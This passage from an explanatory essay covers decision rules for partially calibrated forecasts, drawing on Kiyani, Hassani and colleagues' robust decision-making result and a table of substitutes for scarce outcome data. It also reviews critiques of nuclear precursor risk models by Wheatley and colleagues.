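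Sometimes a committee has to decide now, using forecasts that have passed only some checks. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) look for the decision rule with the highest expected payoff in the worst case consistent with those checks. If the forecasts have passed no checks, the rule ignores them and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so a committee using it would never launch anything. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the rule is to trust them.

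Kiyani and colleagues prove that the rule follows the forecasts fully once they are right on average among the cases where they recommend each action, even if they have not passed stricter checks. This condition is a form of decision calibration. For a launch committee, that means two checks, one for the forecasts that lead to "go" and one for those that lead to "no-go".

Suppose the committee goes ahead at any stated risk below 10%, and half of its "go" forecasts are 1% and half are 9%. If 5% of these cases fail overall, the forecasts pass the "go" check, even though the true risks might be 10% for the first half and 0% for the second. The committee's expected payoff from following the forecasts depends only on how many "go" cases fail, so it is the same for any true risks that average 5%. The forecasts could also be exactly right, and then no other rule does better than following them.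 No other rule therefore has a better worst case.

When forecasts are right only on average within wider bins, the committee should replace each forecast with its bin's average. For example, if the advisor forecasts a 3% risk and the average for the 0% to 20% bin is 8%, the committee should treat the risk as 8%. If its limit is 5%, it would refuse.

Caution of this sort can lead to only fairly small losses. Kiyani and colleagues tested a rule for another partial guarantee on bicycle-hire and Californian house-price data. The rule earned 2% to 4% less than trusting the forecasts under ordinary conditions, but 5% to 7% more under the conditions that were worst for a decision maker who trusted them.

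The theorem reduces the number of properties the auditor has to check, but the remaining ones still need testing. For the "go" forecasts, the auditor compares the total number of failures with the total the advisor predicted. This is the pooled test for unlike events, and with only twelve outcomes it often misses serious errors. The theorem also guarantees only the average payoff, not the payoff of the thirteenth decision.

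### What the twelve decisions gain

| Substitute | Gain for the twelve grave decisions | Assumption that replaces outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Several events to count where there may be no failures | How often a near miss becomes a disaster |
| Forecasts in stages | Some results years before a treaty ends | Other disputes resemble this one, and shared causes are known |
| Rare-event estimation | Failure rates for the five deployments only | The altered model covers every important way to fail |
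| Choosing cases | Almost none, except on simulated decisions | The simulation resembles the real decision |
| Staged release | Many small outcomes, mainly for deployments | Harm at small scale predicts harm at full scale |
| Asking for help | The supervisor's level of safety | The supervisor is reliable on new kinds of case |
| Worst-case rules | Two properties to check instead of one for each forecast | The properties also hold for future decisions |

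Critics of nuclear risk analysis object that such methods move the uncertainty into a model that also lacks outcomes to test it against. The NRC calculates the probability that a precursor would have led to core damage by mapping the observed faults onto accident sequences in its risk models, so the calculation omits any sequence missing from those models. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

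The models also appear to underestimate the worst accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) cites earlier research that found unrealistic assumptions and severe underestimates in nuclear risk assessments. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares modelled losses with the historical record. The models produce almost no losses above $1 billion, whereas the record has a heavy tail with an exponent α of about 0.7. When α is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless there is a limit on how large a loss can be.

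Wheatley and colleagues make a similar comparison for frequency. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a typical target for new plants, implies 0.15 core-damage accidents over the industry's first 15,000 reactor-years. Five reactors had such accidents. Three of the five were at Fukushima and failed in the same disaster, but even if Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of three accidents at that rate is only about 1 in 2,000.

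That comparison is somewhat unfair to current models, because older reactors were more dangerous. The precursor record suggests that the risk at US plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and Wheatley and colleagues think this record supports current estimates of below 1 in 10,000 a year. But the precursor probabilities come largely from the same models they are used to defend. The NRC describes its precursor programme as only a "partial validation" of current practice.

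Wheatley and colleagues consider risk models more useful for comparing designs and finding weaknesses than for giving absolute figures. The models could help a committee a lot in choosing between two launch plans, since many of their errors would affect both plans alike. They would be much less useful for checking whether a risk estimated at 3% is really 3%.
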